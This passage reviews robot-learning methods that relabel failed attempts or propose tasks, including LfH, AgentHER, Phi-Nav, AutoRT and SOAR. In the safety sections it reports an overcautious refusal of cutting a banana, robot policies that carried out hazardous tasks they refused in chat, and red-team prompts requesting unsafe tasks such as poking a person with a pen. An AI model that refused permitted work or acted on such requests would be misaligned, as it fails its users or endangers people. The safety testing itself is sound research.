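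CAST increases this quantity by pairing the same image with different instructions and actions. Where a robot drove straight on, a VLM might suggest "turn right at the orange table", and a simpler policy supplies the movements for the turn. In navigation tests with physical robots, adding these alternatives roughly doubled the success rate. However, the added actions are synthetic, so CAST loses one advantage of hindsight relabelling, that the agent really did what the label describes.

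### Captioners that always answer

A captioning model usually produces a description even when nothing worth learning has happened. Flamingo's answers all became instructions, including the ones about cubes. DIAL improves on this with a confidence threshold, which can leave a demonstration without a new label.

The OIR prompt encourages the language model to overstate what the player did. In its worked example, the player chops a tree, places a table, makes a wooden pickaxe and sleeps, but the sample list of completed instructions includes one that ends with "make stone pickaxe", which the player never did. OIR's separate reward calculation may catch such errors, but a system that only imitated the relabelled attempts would learn from the incorrect labels.

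One response is to give doubtful labels less weight. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, trained a simulated agent to follow directions through buildings. When the agent strayed from the route, a VLM wrote new directions for the path it had taken, and CLIP scored how well these directions matched the images. Success in unfamiliar buildings rose from 57.2% to 62.6% when labels were weighted by this score, but only to 58.6% when every label had full weight.

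It's not clear that the gain came from telling good labels from bad ones. The scores averaged about 0.3 and varied little, so most labels had similar weights. Kim and colleagues tested constant weights of 0.1 and 1, but not 0.3.

*AgentHER* (Ding, March 2026) relabels failed attempts by software agents and uses a second model to check the labels. The attempts come from tasks on websites (the WebArena benchmark) and with online tools (ToolBench). The system first discards attempts with serious errors or no useful results. GPT-4o-mini then summarizes what the agent achieved and writes an instruction that the attempt would satisfy. The second model, Qwen2.5-72B, reads the full record and must reject the instruction unless the record clearly supports every claim in it. If either model's confidence is too low, GPT-4o-mini can try again, up to three tries in total.

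AgentHER accepted new instructions for 71.5% of the 3,000 WebArena failures and 75.5% of the 5,000 ToolBench failures. Adding these relabelled failures to the training data raised success rates by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points on WebArena and 7.6 to 11.4 on ToolBench, depending on the model, compared with training only on successful attempts. The WebArena success rate of a model with 7 billion parameters rose from 17.8% to 26.5%.

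Most of this gain came from the relabelling itself. The same model reached 25.7% success when only GPT-4o-mini judged the labels. Human raters found 5.9% of those labels invalid (10 labels), compared with 2.9% (4 labels) after the second check. Removing the confidence threshold had a larger effect, raising the share of invalid labels to 15% and lowering success to 22.3%. Even with the second check, a fallback rule can admit a label that only GPT-4o-mini has approved.

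Such a check can miss errors, as one of Ding's examples shows. An agent had to list which of a user's open issues on a software project had gone 30 days without an update. It found 11 open issues, filtered them by date and reported "8 open issues, all recent". The new instruction was to list all open issues, with their labels and dates, and both models approved it because the agent had retrieved all 11. But a model that copies this attempt learns to apply a date filter that isn't in the instruction and to report 8 issues instead of 11.

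Ding tested AgentHER only on software tasks, not on robots. A software agent's record contains the result of each action as text, so the second model can compare the record with the instruction line by line. For a robot, the second model would have to compare the instruction with video.

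## Learning from Hindsight: relabelling a robot's failures during training

Learning from Hindsight (LfH) uses video of a robot's failed attempts to relabel them with new instructions while the robot's policy is still training. Xu and colleagues released the method in July 2026 and revised the paper in October under the title *Learning More from Less*. Sumers and colleagues' agent learned by imitating its relabelled attempts, whereas LfH uses reinforcement learning, so attempts that fail at the new instruction also affect the policy.

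LfH trains vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies built on a VLM. A VLA takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Researchers usually train it first to copy human demonstrations, then use reinforcement learning to improve it on tasks the demonstrations didn't cover. Reinforcement learning often stalls at the start because the policy almost never succeeds.

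### Why eight failures teach nothing

LfH builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models to solve maths problems. The model writes many answers to the same question, and training compares each answer with the others. For a robot, the group consists of several attempts at the same instruction. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

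Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a robot tries eight times to put a green container in a bowl and succeeds once. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the attempts give no training signal. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Eight successes also give no signal, but then the policy has little left to learn.

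A weak policy fails every attempt in most groups. If it succeeds 5% of the time, it fails all eight attempts in about 66% of groups, and if it succeeds 1% of the time, in about 92%.

*Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, discards these groups and replaces them, but only after the attempts have finished. On a physical robot, each discarded attempt takes up time on the machine. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and the share of problems on which all its answers were wrong. This correlation doesn't prove that the missing signal lowered performance, since a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

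### One new instruction for the whole group

LfH relabels every group with an average reward below 0.8, which in a group of eight means six successes or fewer. It picks one of the failed attempts at random and shows the video to a VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, along with the original instruction and a list of the objects in the scene. The VLM must either describe what the robot did as a new instruction of fewer than 20 words or answer "Nothing" if the robot only hovered or moved erratically without touching anything. If it answers "Nothing", LfH leaves that attempt out of the relabelling.

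In a second set of queries, the same VLM scores all the attempts in the group against the new instruction. It is prompted to compare the first and last frames, list what moved, and check each requirement against what is visible in the last frame. It answers yes, no or unsure, which give rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5.

Suppose the robot never touched the green container but often reached for a roll of tape, and the VLM proposes "put the tape in the bowl". The rewards might then be as follows.

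| Attempts | What the robot did | Original reward | New reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Put the tape in the bowl | 0 | 1 | +1.21 |
| 4 | Left the tape where the camera can't show whether it is in the bowl | 0 | 0.5 | +0.13 |
| 5, 6, 7 and 8 | Dropped the tape on the table or missed it | 0 | 0 | −0.94 |

The average is now 0.4375 and the standard deviation is 0.46. Under the instruction about the tape, training reinforces the first three attempts and discourages the last four. The robot still learns nothing from this group about how to move the green container.

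All eight attempts in a group must share one instruction because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within the group. If the VLM wrote a separate instruction that correctly described each attempt, all eight rewards would be 1 and all eight advantages would be 0. Separate instructions work for methods that imitate relabelled attempts. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies such a method to language models, rewriting the instruction based on feedback and then training with supervised learning.

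An "unsure" answer can raise or lower an attempt's advantage, depending on the results of the other attempts. In the example, it gives attempt 4 a slight push upwards. But if the other seven attempts had clearly failed, dividing by the small standard deviation would give the unsure attempt an advantage of +2.65, the same as for a definite success. If the other seven had succeeded, it would get −2.65.

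### Training under an instruction the robot never received

The robot made all eight attempts while trying to follow the instruction about the green container. Given the instruction about the tape, the policy might have moved the robot differently. Hindsight experience replay avoids this problem by using an off-policy algorithm, but GRPO assumes that the data come from roughly the policy it is training.

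The usual remedy is importance sampling, which weights the data by how likely it would have been under the new conditions. For a single action, the weight is

ratio = π(action | image, new instruction) / π_old(action | image, original instruction),

where π is the policy in training and π_old is the version that made the attempt. If a movement had a probability of 0.20 under the original instruction and has 0.15 under the new one, its ratio is 0.75.

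*Hindsight policy gradients* derives an exact correction. A reward late in an attempt depends on every action before it, so its weight is the product of those actions' ratios. Learning with this correction was unstable in preliminary experiments, probably because the weights varied so much. The published experiments therefore used weights normalized across attempts, which makes learning steadier but introduces some bias.

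The product can also shrink towards zero over a long attempt, even if the individual ratios aren't extreme. With 200 actions and a ratio of 0.95 for each, it would be about 0.00004. Because the product multiplies the size of the update, such an attempt would have practically no effect on the policy.

LfH instead weights each action only by its own ratio. This keeps the weights from collapsing over a long attempt, but it is biased because it ignores how the robot reached its current position. A policy that was trying to fetch the tape from the start might never have moved its gripper to the green container, yet training treats the images from there as a normal part of fetching tape. Ordinary GRPO makes the same approximation, but the policy that acted and the policy in training are only a few updates apart. In LfH they also have different instructions, so the bias could be larger.

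Xu and colleagues also limited the relabelled data's influence on training. Early on, noisy rewards sometimes produced a very large loss for a relabelled group, so they capped this loss at about the 85th percentile of its early values. They then weighted it to have roughly the same influence as the loss from the original instructions.

### The microwave and LIBERO-PRO

The first experiment used one task from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The robot had to close a microwave, which its policy, a version of the VLA π0.5, never managed before training. With GRPO alone, success stayed at zero and training discarded almost every group. With LfH, nearly 80% of the groups were usable and success reached 60%.

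Surprisingly, the new instructions had little to do with microwaves. The robot kept grasping or bumping into a mug, so the VLM labelled these attempts with instructions about the mug. Xu and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to associate the movements with those instructions, which made it less likely to produce them when told to close the microwave. It would then try other movements, some of which might earn the real reward. Videos from the middle of training fit this explanation. The GRPO policy kept approaching the same mug in much the same way, while the LfH policy's behaviour was more varied.

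The explanation is also plausible because VLAs trained on LIBERO often ignore their instructions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models in *LIBERO-PRO* that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks. A robot told to pick up the salad dressing reached for the usual spot even when the bottle was missing, and grasped a can of soup that had taken its place. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" hardly changed its movements. As Glossop and colleagues argued about robots and drawers, a policy doesn't need to learn to use instructions if the scene already predicts the action. Relabelling makes the instructions useful for predicting the action, because the same scene appears with instructions about mugs as well as microwaves.

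LIBERO-PRO changes the standard tasks in several ways. Xu and colleagues mainly used the versions that keep a familiar scene but require a different object or action. They trained π0.5 for 40 steps with 64 attempts per step and repeated each experiment with four random seeds.

LfH matched GRPO's final performance in about 5 steps (about 320 attempts), while GRPO took nearly 30 steps (about 1,900 attempts). Xu and colleagues describe this as a fivefold improvement in efficiency. LfH also outperformed GRPO with rewards from Robometer, a learned model that scores progress towards the original instruction. Both alternatives could use only 20–40% of their groups, compared with 70–80% for LfH.

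Two other VLAs, GR00T and OpenVLA-OFT, also improved more with LfH than with GRPO alone. In a preliminary test, LfH also helped when the instruction stayed the same and only the objects had moved. This is harder to explain, since a policy gains less from better language understanding when the instruction is familiar. Practice at handling objects in the new positions may have helped.

The main results are relative gains, defined as the new success rate divided by the starting rate, minus 1. A gain of 1 could mean an improvement from 20% to 40% or from 2% to 4%. Since the policies started with success rates close to zero, a large gain doesn't necessarily mean the robot became reliable.

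π0.5's baseline success rate on these tasks is also uncertain. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) explain in *RageVLA* that the benchmark's usual software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which still contains the old task, so the policy receives the old instruction while the program checks for the new goal. The public leaderboard gives π0.5 a success rate of 1% on the changed tasks, but an independent test that used the new instructions found 26%. Xu and colleagues started from a different version of π0.5, trained on only a few demonstrations, so neither figure is that version's baseline. But published success rates on LIBERO-PRO are hard to compare without knowing which instruction the policy received.

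More varied demonstrations can address the same weakness without reinforcement learning. Singh and Kanjilal rearranged the LIBERO demonstrations in simulation to produce about 130,000 new ones, with randomly placed objects and reworded instructions. A policy less than a tenth the size of π0.5 then succeeded on 52% of the changed tasks. Training its vision system relied on exact object positions from the simulator, though, and they haven't tried the policy on a physical robot.

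### What the controls rule out

LfH changes both the instructions and the rewards, and it makes more groups usable. To find out which of these matters, Xu and colleagues tried them separately on LIBERO-PRO. One version replaced the original instruction with a paraphrase and kept the original rewards. The other kept the original instruction and used the VLM to score the attempts. Both did slightly better than GRPO but much worse than LfH.

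A third version assigned random rewards so that groups of failures no longer had identical scores, but this also helped only a little. The benefit therefore depends on the new rewards reflecting what the robot did, not just on the rewards being varied.

Training more often on the same attempts didn't close the gap either, and sometimes made the policy worse. This was true of both GRPO and PPO, the algorithm that Eureka uses. Training again on a failed attempt under its original instruction adds no information about what the robot achieved.

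LfH worked better when it relabelled all groups with an average below 0.8 than when it relabelled only those in which every attempt had failed. So part of its advantage comes from groups that GRPO could already use. Relabelling every group was also worse than using the 0.8 threshold, probably because the extra labels distracted the policy from instructions it was already learning well.

Each safeguard in the prompts also helped. Without the "Nothing" option, the VLM had to report a false achievement when the robot had only moved its arm around. Without "unsure", it had to guess when an object was out of sight. When the list of objects was removed, it used inconsistent names for the same object. A simulator provides this list automatically, but on a physical robot a person or another model has to supply it.

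### A physical arm with a human judge

Xu and colleagues also tested LfH on a Franka FR3, a robot arm common in research. They first trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each of nine tasks, such as putting the tape in the top drawer or the green container on the bottom rack. The policy then failed every attempt at a new task, putting the green container in the bowl, often because it grasped the tape whatever the instruction was.

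GRPO and LfH each had 160 attempts, in five rounds of 32. A person watched every attempt and decided whether the robot had completed the commanded task, and both methods used these judgements as rewards. LfH used the VLM only to name and score the alternative tasks. It therefore learned more from each attempt but still needed a human judge.

Success rose from 0% to 56% (18 of 32 test trials) with LfH and to 22% (7 of 32) with GRPO. Chance in the testing alone would rarely produce a difference this large, but each method had only one training run, and a lucky early success can make a big difference when a policy starts at 0% success. The simulation results, with four seeds each, are better evidence that LfH learns faster.

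The relabelled instructions on the Franka arm included "pick up the tape" and "move the tape to the bowl". The first could teach the policy to grasp the tape in response to some instructions but not others. The second gave the policy its first example of the bowl as a destination, because in the demonstrations the robot had moved the bowl but had never put anything in it.

Relabelling took little time compared with running a physical robot. In the simulation experiments, it added about 155 seconds per training step on eight H100 graphics processors. On the Franka arm, 32 attempts of up to 30 seconds each can take 16 minutes, not counting the time needed to put the objects back.

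### When relabelling doesn't help

LfH needs failures that differ from one another. If the robot picks up the tape in all eight attempts, "pick up the tape" correctly describes each one, so every new reward is 1 and the group is as useless to GRPO as eight failures were. If the robot hovers over the table every time, the VLM should answer "Nothing", and there is no new instruction. In the microwave experiment, about 20% of the groups remained unusable after relabelling.

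Adding randomness to the robot's movements can produce more varied failures. Xu and colleagues found that a moderate amount helped both methods, but helped LfH more than GRPO. Too much made the attempts incoherent and less useful for learning.

Another way to get different behaviour is to change the instruction during the attempt. *CoachSI* (2026) uses a coach that guides the robot through a task with a series of more helpful instructions. It keeps only the successful attempts and replaces the coach's instructions with the original one, so that the recording shows the robot completing the task without help. LfH instead replaces the original instruction with one that matches what the robot did. It can therefore use attempts that never come close to completing the original task, whereas *CoachSI* needs the robot to succeed with coaching.

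The VLM's mistakes are a more serious problem for LfH. In one example, the robot was told to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the VLM relabelled the attempt as "pour the wine bottle's contents into the bowl". The second set of queries should reject such a description, but the same model answers them using the same video, so it may well repeat its mistake. LMA3 had this weakness too, although its model read a text record of what had happened. AgentHER used a different model for its second check.

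The random-reward experiment shows that the VLM's scores are better than chance, but not that they are accurate. LfH is partly protected from scoring errors because the reward for the commanded task still comes from the simulator or a person. A false positive therefore teaches the policy the wrong response to an alternative instruction, which may matter less if nobody ever gives that instruction. But LfH works by transferring skills between instructions, so errors could transfer too.

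LfH can also reward luck, because it chooses the new instruction to fit one particular attempt. If the tape rolled into the bowl by accident and the other seven attempts failed, the lucky attempt would get the largest possible advantage. The "Nothing" option filters out some accidental movements, but not those with an impressive result.

### Phi-Nav: relabelling a whole route

Many robot instructions specify an object's final position, and LfH's scoring prompt mostly checks the last frame. Directions through a building, such as "turn left at the mirror and stop at the kitchen counter", also specify a route, so an agent that reaches the counter another way hasn't followed them.

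Phi-Nav, published in July 2026, is the method used in Kim and colleagues' navigation experiment with weighted labels. As the agent follows a set of directions, the simulator provides the correct action at each step, and the agent trains to predict it, even after leaving the intended route. The agent sometimes takes the correct action and sometimes its own choice. The VLM then writes directions that match the whole journey. Finally, the agent trains on the journey again, using the new directions as its instruction and copying the actions it took.

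Suppose the original directions say to turn left in a hallway and the agent turns right. In the first round of training, the agent learns to turn left when given these directions. In the second, it learns to turn right when given different directions, which might mention a mirror on the right. Because the view is the same in both cases, the agent has to use the words to choose between the two turns.

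Because Phi-Nav uses imitation, each journey can have its own directions, and the method doesn't need a group with mixed results. But the agent copies everything it did, including any loops or detours. Good directions would have to mention these, and the agent would then learn to make a detour only when told to.

The VLM's prompt includes one human-written example to show the usual style of directions. Without it, the VLM's directions were wordier or more inventive than those in the test. On a measure that combines success with the directness of the route, the original agent scored 49.2, Phi-Nav without the example scored 50.6, and the full method scored 52.7.

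The improvement also depended heavily on the choice of VLM. Success rose from 57.2% to 62.6% with a 7-billion-parameter VLM, but only to 58.1% with a 3-billion-parameter version of the same model. A newer model with 8 billion parameters reached 60.1%, so a newer or slightly larger VLM isn't always a better relabeller.

On a second set of routes, where the directions average about 120 words instead of 32, success rose by only one percentage point. Kim and colleagues suggest that long routes are harder for the VLM to describe in such detail. A simpler type of agent gained only one to two points on the shorter directions.

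Phi-Nav also slightly reduced the need for human demonstrations. With 90% of them, it did better than the original agent with all of them. It still relies on a simulator to provide the correct action at every point in the building, just as the Franka arm relied on a person to judge every attempt.

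## AutoRT and SOAR: robots that propose their own tasks

With LfH, a robot learns more from its failures, but people still choose the tasks it attempts. Two systems from 2024 used language models and VLMs to make some of those choices for physical robots. AutoRT, from Google DeepMind, sent a fleet of robots around office buildings to collect data on tasks that a language model proposed. SOAR, from the University of California, Berkeley, let five robot arms choose tasks from a list, score their own attempts and train on the results.

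A bad goal is more dangerous with a physical robot than in LMA3's text kitchen, because the robot might break something or hurt someone. AutoRT therefore checked its proposals against a written set of rules called a robot constitution.

### How AutoRT finds something to do

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) used robots with one arm, a mobile base and a camera on the head. Each episode had six steps.

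1. Navigate. The robot drives to a place with objects, using a map of the building.
2. Describe. A VLM describes the camera image and lists five objects, such as a sponge, a napkin and a snack.
3. Propose. A language model reads this description, along with the constitution, and proposes several tasks.
4. Filter. A second call to the language model compares each task with the rules and with what the robot can do. It either names a way to carry out the task or rejects it with a reason.
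5. Act. The program picks one of the accepted tasks at random and the robot attempts it.
6. Score. The program measures how much the recorded images differ from earlier ones, and the robot starts again.

The robot can carry out a task in three ways. A person can operate it remotely, a hand-written script can pick up an object, or RT-2, an earlier VLA, can control the arm. The program randomly selects one of these before step 3 and adjusts the prompt to match. For the script, every task must consist of "pick" and an object. For remote operation, the prompt rules out "boring" tasks and suggests dexterous ones, such as putting a key in a lock.

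In a test with 75 tasks per method, 83% of the language model's proposals were feasible, compared with 52% for a method that combined random verbs with objects in the scene and produced instructions like "open keyboard". Adding guidance such as "collect gardening tasks" to the prompt raised the share of relevant proposals from 28% to 61%, although the share of feasible ones fell slightly.

Ahn and colleagues designed AutoRT only to collect data. It has a goal generator but no relabeller, and no policy learns while the robots are working.

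### 77,000 episodes, mostly simple pickups

AutoRT ran for about seven months in four buildings. It used 53 robots, with more than 20 working at once at peak, and recorded about 77,000 episodes with more than 6,650 different instructions.

| What controlled the robot | Episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written script | 73,293 | 21% |
| Person operating it remotely | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% |

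About 95% of the episodes were scripted attempts to pick something up, and the objects and surroundings varied much more than the movements. RT-2 rarely succeeded because the offices were so different from the scenes in its training data, so Ahn and colleagues used it less often.

In AutoRT, one person supervised three to five mobile robots or up to eight stationary ones. A supervisor had to keep every robot in sight unless barriers enclosed the work area. The robots paused if the force on a joint was too high, and each had an emergency stop button. People removed dangerous objects in advance.

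The supervisors influenced the goals too. AutoRT can propose tasks only for objects it sees, and in an office those are mostly office supplies. Every day, people therefore scattered toys, soda cans and other items around the buildings. In a pilot study, the robot announced the diversity score of each episode, and the supervisor rearranged the scene to raise it. The resulting scenes included crooked tables and overturned recycling bins.

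It isn't clear how useful the data were for training. Ahn and colleagues added them to the training data for RT-1, a smaller robot policy. Its success at picking things up from different heights rose from 0 of 24 trials to 3 of 24, and at wiping from 1 of 10 to 3 of 10. Differences this small could be due to chance. Ahn and colleagues also point out that such varied data contain few examples of any one task, which makes them harder to learn from.

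### The robot constitution

The constitution is a short list of rules in plain English, which the program inserts into the prompts for proposing and filtering tasks. Ahn and colleagues took the idea from Constitutional AI, where a language model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles. There are four kinds of rules.

- Foundational rules adapt the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". The robot may not injure a human, must protect itself and must obey orders, in that order of priority.
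- Safety rules forbid tasks involving living things, sharp objects or electrical devices.
- Embodiment rules describe the robot's limits. It can't lift anything heavier than a book, and with only one arm it can't open a bottle.
- A guidance rule holds an optional human command, such as the gardening theme.

Asimov's robots must obey people even at the risk of their own destruction. In AutoRT, Ahn and colleagues ranked self-protection above obedience because people's requests were more likely to endanger the robots than the robots were to endanger people. They also removed Asimov's ban on letting humans come to harm through inaction, since the robots could do little to prevent such harm.

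The rules still need interpretation. Taken literally, the ban on tasks involving living things would forbid watering a plant, but an example in the filter's prompt approves that task.

### Did the rules remove unsafe proposals?

Ahn and colleagues first checked 259 proposals from 64 ordinary scenes and judged 31 of them unsafe or infeasible. The filter rejected 17 of these and 28 acceptable proposals, raising the share of acceptable tasks from 88% to 93%. The 14 bad proposals that got through were all for remote operation, where the prompt encourages unusual tasks, and the human operators refused to carry them out.

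A harder test used five scenes with people, sharp items or lifelike toy animals. The researchers varied the prompts for both steps, and in one proposal prompt they requested bad tasks, with examples such as "pick pen and poke person". The table shows how many of the remaining tasks were safe and feasible.

| Prompt for proposing tasks | No filter | Filter without the rules | Filter with the rules |
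|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 (27%) | 11 of 43 (26%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Doesn't mention the rules | 9 of 50 (18%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Includes the rules | 35 of 50 (70%) | 26 of 39 (67%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

The rules made a large difference at either step. A filter without them was practically useless, even though its worked examples included rejections of tasks like "Pick person". Even with the rules in both prompts, one in six of the tasks that passed the filter was bad.

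The filter was also less effective when the model was told to follow the rules. It removed 10 of the 15 bad tasks proposed in that case, compared with 34 of the 36 proposed when the prompt asked for bad tasks. The bad tasks proposed under the rules were probably less obvious, and they are the kind a working system would produce.

AutoRT's language model never receives the image, so if the VLM doesn't mention a knife, neither the proposal step nor the filter can take it into account. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a similar lack of information in simulated robots that revise their own working instructions. All seven unsafe episodes in its tests occurred under revised instructions. In each one, the back of a gripper finger, which sits 12 millimetres lower than the fingertip, made contact first. The robot's tools reported only the position of the tip,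 so the agent could not learn how much clearance it needed.

Recent evidence supports making the safety check a separate step. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a robot policy attempted the assigned hazardous task in all 15 trials, but a separate check identified the harm every time. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), which tested seven models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also concludes that refusals in text don't carry over to robot control.

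### ASIMOV: generating the rules and testing them

Pierre Sermanet and Alex Irpan, who had both worked on AutoRT, later argued that a hand-written constitution can't anticipate enough unusual dangers. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) generates the rules from images instead. The process starts with a harmless picture from a robot's camera. A VLM suggests a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a chainsaw, and an image model edits the picture. The VLM then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. One resulting rule is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

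A language model merges thousands of such rules into a constitution, leaving out duplicates and rules that conflict with others. It can then amend each rule by generating a situation where the rule gives the wrong result and rewriting the rule to cover that case. For example, a rule against ever injuring a human would prevent a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended rule requires the robot to minimize harm instead.

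The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, which also draws on hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. A model reads about a situation, sometimes with an image, and decides whether an instruction is undesirable or breaks the constitution. The score is how often its answers match human judgements. A second version of the test prompts the model to reverse its sense of good and bad but still follow its constitution strictly. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

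| Constitution | Normal prompt | Reversed values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues present 84.3% as their best result, but most of the improvement in this average comes from the reversed prompt. With a normal prompt, the best constitution adds only about four percentage points. The comparison with no constitution is also uneven, because the model without one has to judge whether an instruction is undesirable just after being told to reverse such judgements. The 84.3% score was the highest among 339 constitutions, so part of it may be luck.

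The highest-scoring constitution is nearly 300,000 characters long, which makes it slow for a robot to use and hard for a person to check. The version with 32 rules is about 24 times shorter and scores only two points lower. Rules can also make a model too strict. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because of a rule about protecting fragile items.

*Refusals That Bend* (2026) gives robot planners a constitution of 63 rules, several of which match Sermanet and colleagues' generated rules word for word.

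*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of ASIMOV that includes videos and questions about a robot's physical limits. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They were much worse at applying rules like AutoRT's embodiment rules to an image. For example, a model might be told that each of the robot's arms can lift 10 kilograms and asked to point to the objects it can safely pick up. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of answers included an object that broke the rule.

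These models are now more than a year old, but it remains a concern that a model can name a danger and still fail to act on it. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that rule-following and yes-or-no tests don't adequately show whether a model understands hazards.

The 2026 version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests decisions instead. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, a model controlling a robot has to refuse tasks that break its operating limits, stop the robot in an emergency, avoid giving the VLA tasks it can't do, and ask a person for help when an instruction is ambiguous. AutoRT's filter made similar decisions in 2024, but the model now also has to intervene while the robot is moving.

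### SOAR's four parts

AutoRT collected data but left training for later. *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOAR (Scaled Collection for Autonomous Improvement), which also trained on the data it collected. Five WidowX arms, each at its own table, practised tasks and then trained on the attempts that a VLM judged successful.

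#### Choosing a task

Zhou and colleagues wrote a list of tasks for each scene, and CogVLM, the VLM, only selects the ones that currently make sense. For example, the robot can open a drawer only if it is closed. The researchers would have preferred the VLM to invent tasks, but CogVLM didn't account well enough for the robot's limits and might suggest opening a microwave that the arm couldn't reach.

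Among the feasible tasks, SOAR chooses the task τ with the highest value of

√( log(N + 1) / (n(τ) + 1) ),

where n(τ) is the number of times the robot has attempted that task and N is the total number of attempts at all the tasks that are currently feasible.

Suppose a carrot and a spoon are lying next to a bowl. The robot has tried to put the carrot in the bowl 30 times and the spoon 9 times, so N is 39.

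| Task | Attempts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Put the carrot in the bowl | 30 | √(3.69 / 31) = 0.34 |
| Put the spoon in the bowl | 9 | √(3.69 / 10) = 0.61 |

SOAR chooses the spoon. Its formula comes from the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm but omits the term that favours options that have worked well. Because N is the same for every task, the formula always selects the feasible task with the fewest attempts. Unlike learning progress, it doesn't use the robot's results, so SOAR would practise a hopeless task as often as a useful one if CogVLM kept labelling it feasible.

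Once the spoon is in the bowl, the robot can no longer put it there, but it can take it out. Pairs of opposite tasks like these let the robot continue without anyone resetting the table. If an attempt fails, CogVLM looks for feasible tasks in the resulting scene.

#### Drawing the subgoal

In SOAR, an image-editing model called SuSIE takes the current camera image and the instruction, and generates a picture of what the scene should look like a little later, perhaps with the gripper around the spoon. The policy receives this picture instead of the instruction and controls the robot for 20 steps to reproduce it. SuSIE then generates the next picture. Each attempt uses five pictures.

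SuSIE was pretrained on internet images and then fine-tuned on robot data, so it can often handle objects that are new to the policy. The images it generates also vary between attempts, which adds some useful randomness to the robot's movements while keeping them directed at the task.

#### Checking the result

After the robot attempts a task, CogVLM classifies the attempt as successful or not from the last frame. SOAR trains only on the attempts classified as successful.

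*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a newer model that judges success from video instead of just the last frame, and can detect spills and slips along the way. But when sorting video frames into five levels of progress, it was right only 57.4% of the time.

#### Training on what the robot reached

The policy, which controls the arm, learns by imitation. For each moment in an accepted attempt, the program takes a later frame from the same attempt as the goal and trains the policy to reproduce the robot's action. This is hindsight relabelling with pictures as goals. The VLM and SuSIE don't change, so only the policy improves.

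### From 28% to 57%

Zhou and colleagues tested SOAR in ten scenes. In eight, the robot had to move objects, and the other two involved a drawer and a piece of cloth. The policy first trained on BridgeData V2, an existing robot dataset, and the arms then practised for about 120 robot hours. When the policy also trained on the robot's own attempts in each scene, average success rose from 28% to 57%, with improvement in all ten scenes.

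The researchers released a larger dataset of 30,582 trajectories, collected over a few weeks with 53 sets of objects. Each trajectory includes the instruction, the five subgoal images and the VLM's verdict.

To find out whether the pictures mattered, Zhou and colleagues also used the same attempts to train a policy that takes the instruction directly. They compared the two policies on six tasks in three of the scenes.

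| Training data | SOAR | Direct language conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset only | 33% | 0% |
| Plus the robot's attempts in the same scene | 58% | 32% |
| Plus the robot's attempts in all ten scenes | 65% | 28% |

SOAR outperformed the direct policy with every dataset, but it had much of that lead from the start. The direct policy had not been trained on the names of these objects, while SuSIE could draw on its earlier training. Practice in the same scene improved the direct policy by 32 percentage points and SOAR by 25.

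The last row is better evidence for image goals, because attempts from other scenes helped SOAR but not the direct policy. However, each task's success rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten trials per task. SOAR's increase from 58% to 65% would then be four more successes in 60 trials.

DIAL, the labelling method from Xiao and colleagues, and RoboFuME, which uses reinforcement learning, never succeeded at two tasks on which SOAR succeeded 80% and 70% of the time. But both methods normally rely on expert demonstrations, and Zhou and colleagues gave them the robot's own attempts instead, so the result shows only that they work poorly with such data.

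### Why image goals tolerate wrong success labels

Suppose SOAR tells the robot to open a drawer. The gripper slips off the handle, and the VLM mistakenly accepts the attempt. The direct policy learns

π(action | current image, "open the drawer"),

so it trains on the wrong movements for this instruction. SOAR's policy learns

π(action | current image, later image).

The later image shows the gripper beside a closed drawer, where these movements led. The example is correct, though not much use for learning to open drawers. As in the original hindsight experience replay, the program takes the goal from what happened, and no model has to describe it.

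The VLM's success and language labels determine which attempts SOAR trains on. Zhou and colleagues say that SOAR doesn't use these labels, which is true of the goals in the training examples but not of how the attempts are selected. If the VLM consistently accepted attempts in which the gripper only hovered over the carrot, those attempts would accumulate in the training data. Random mistakes do less harm, since they add some irrelevant examples and discard some useful ones.

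Image goals don't protect against lucky outcomes either, since the later image is real even if the robot's movements wouldn't usually produce it.

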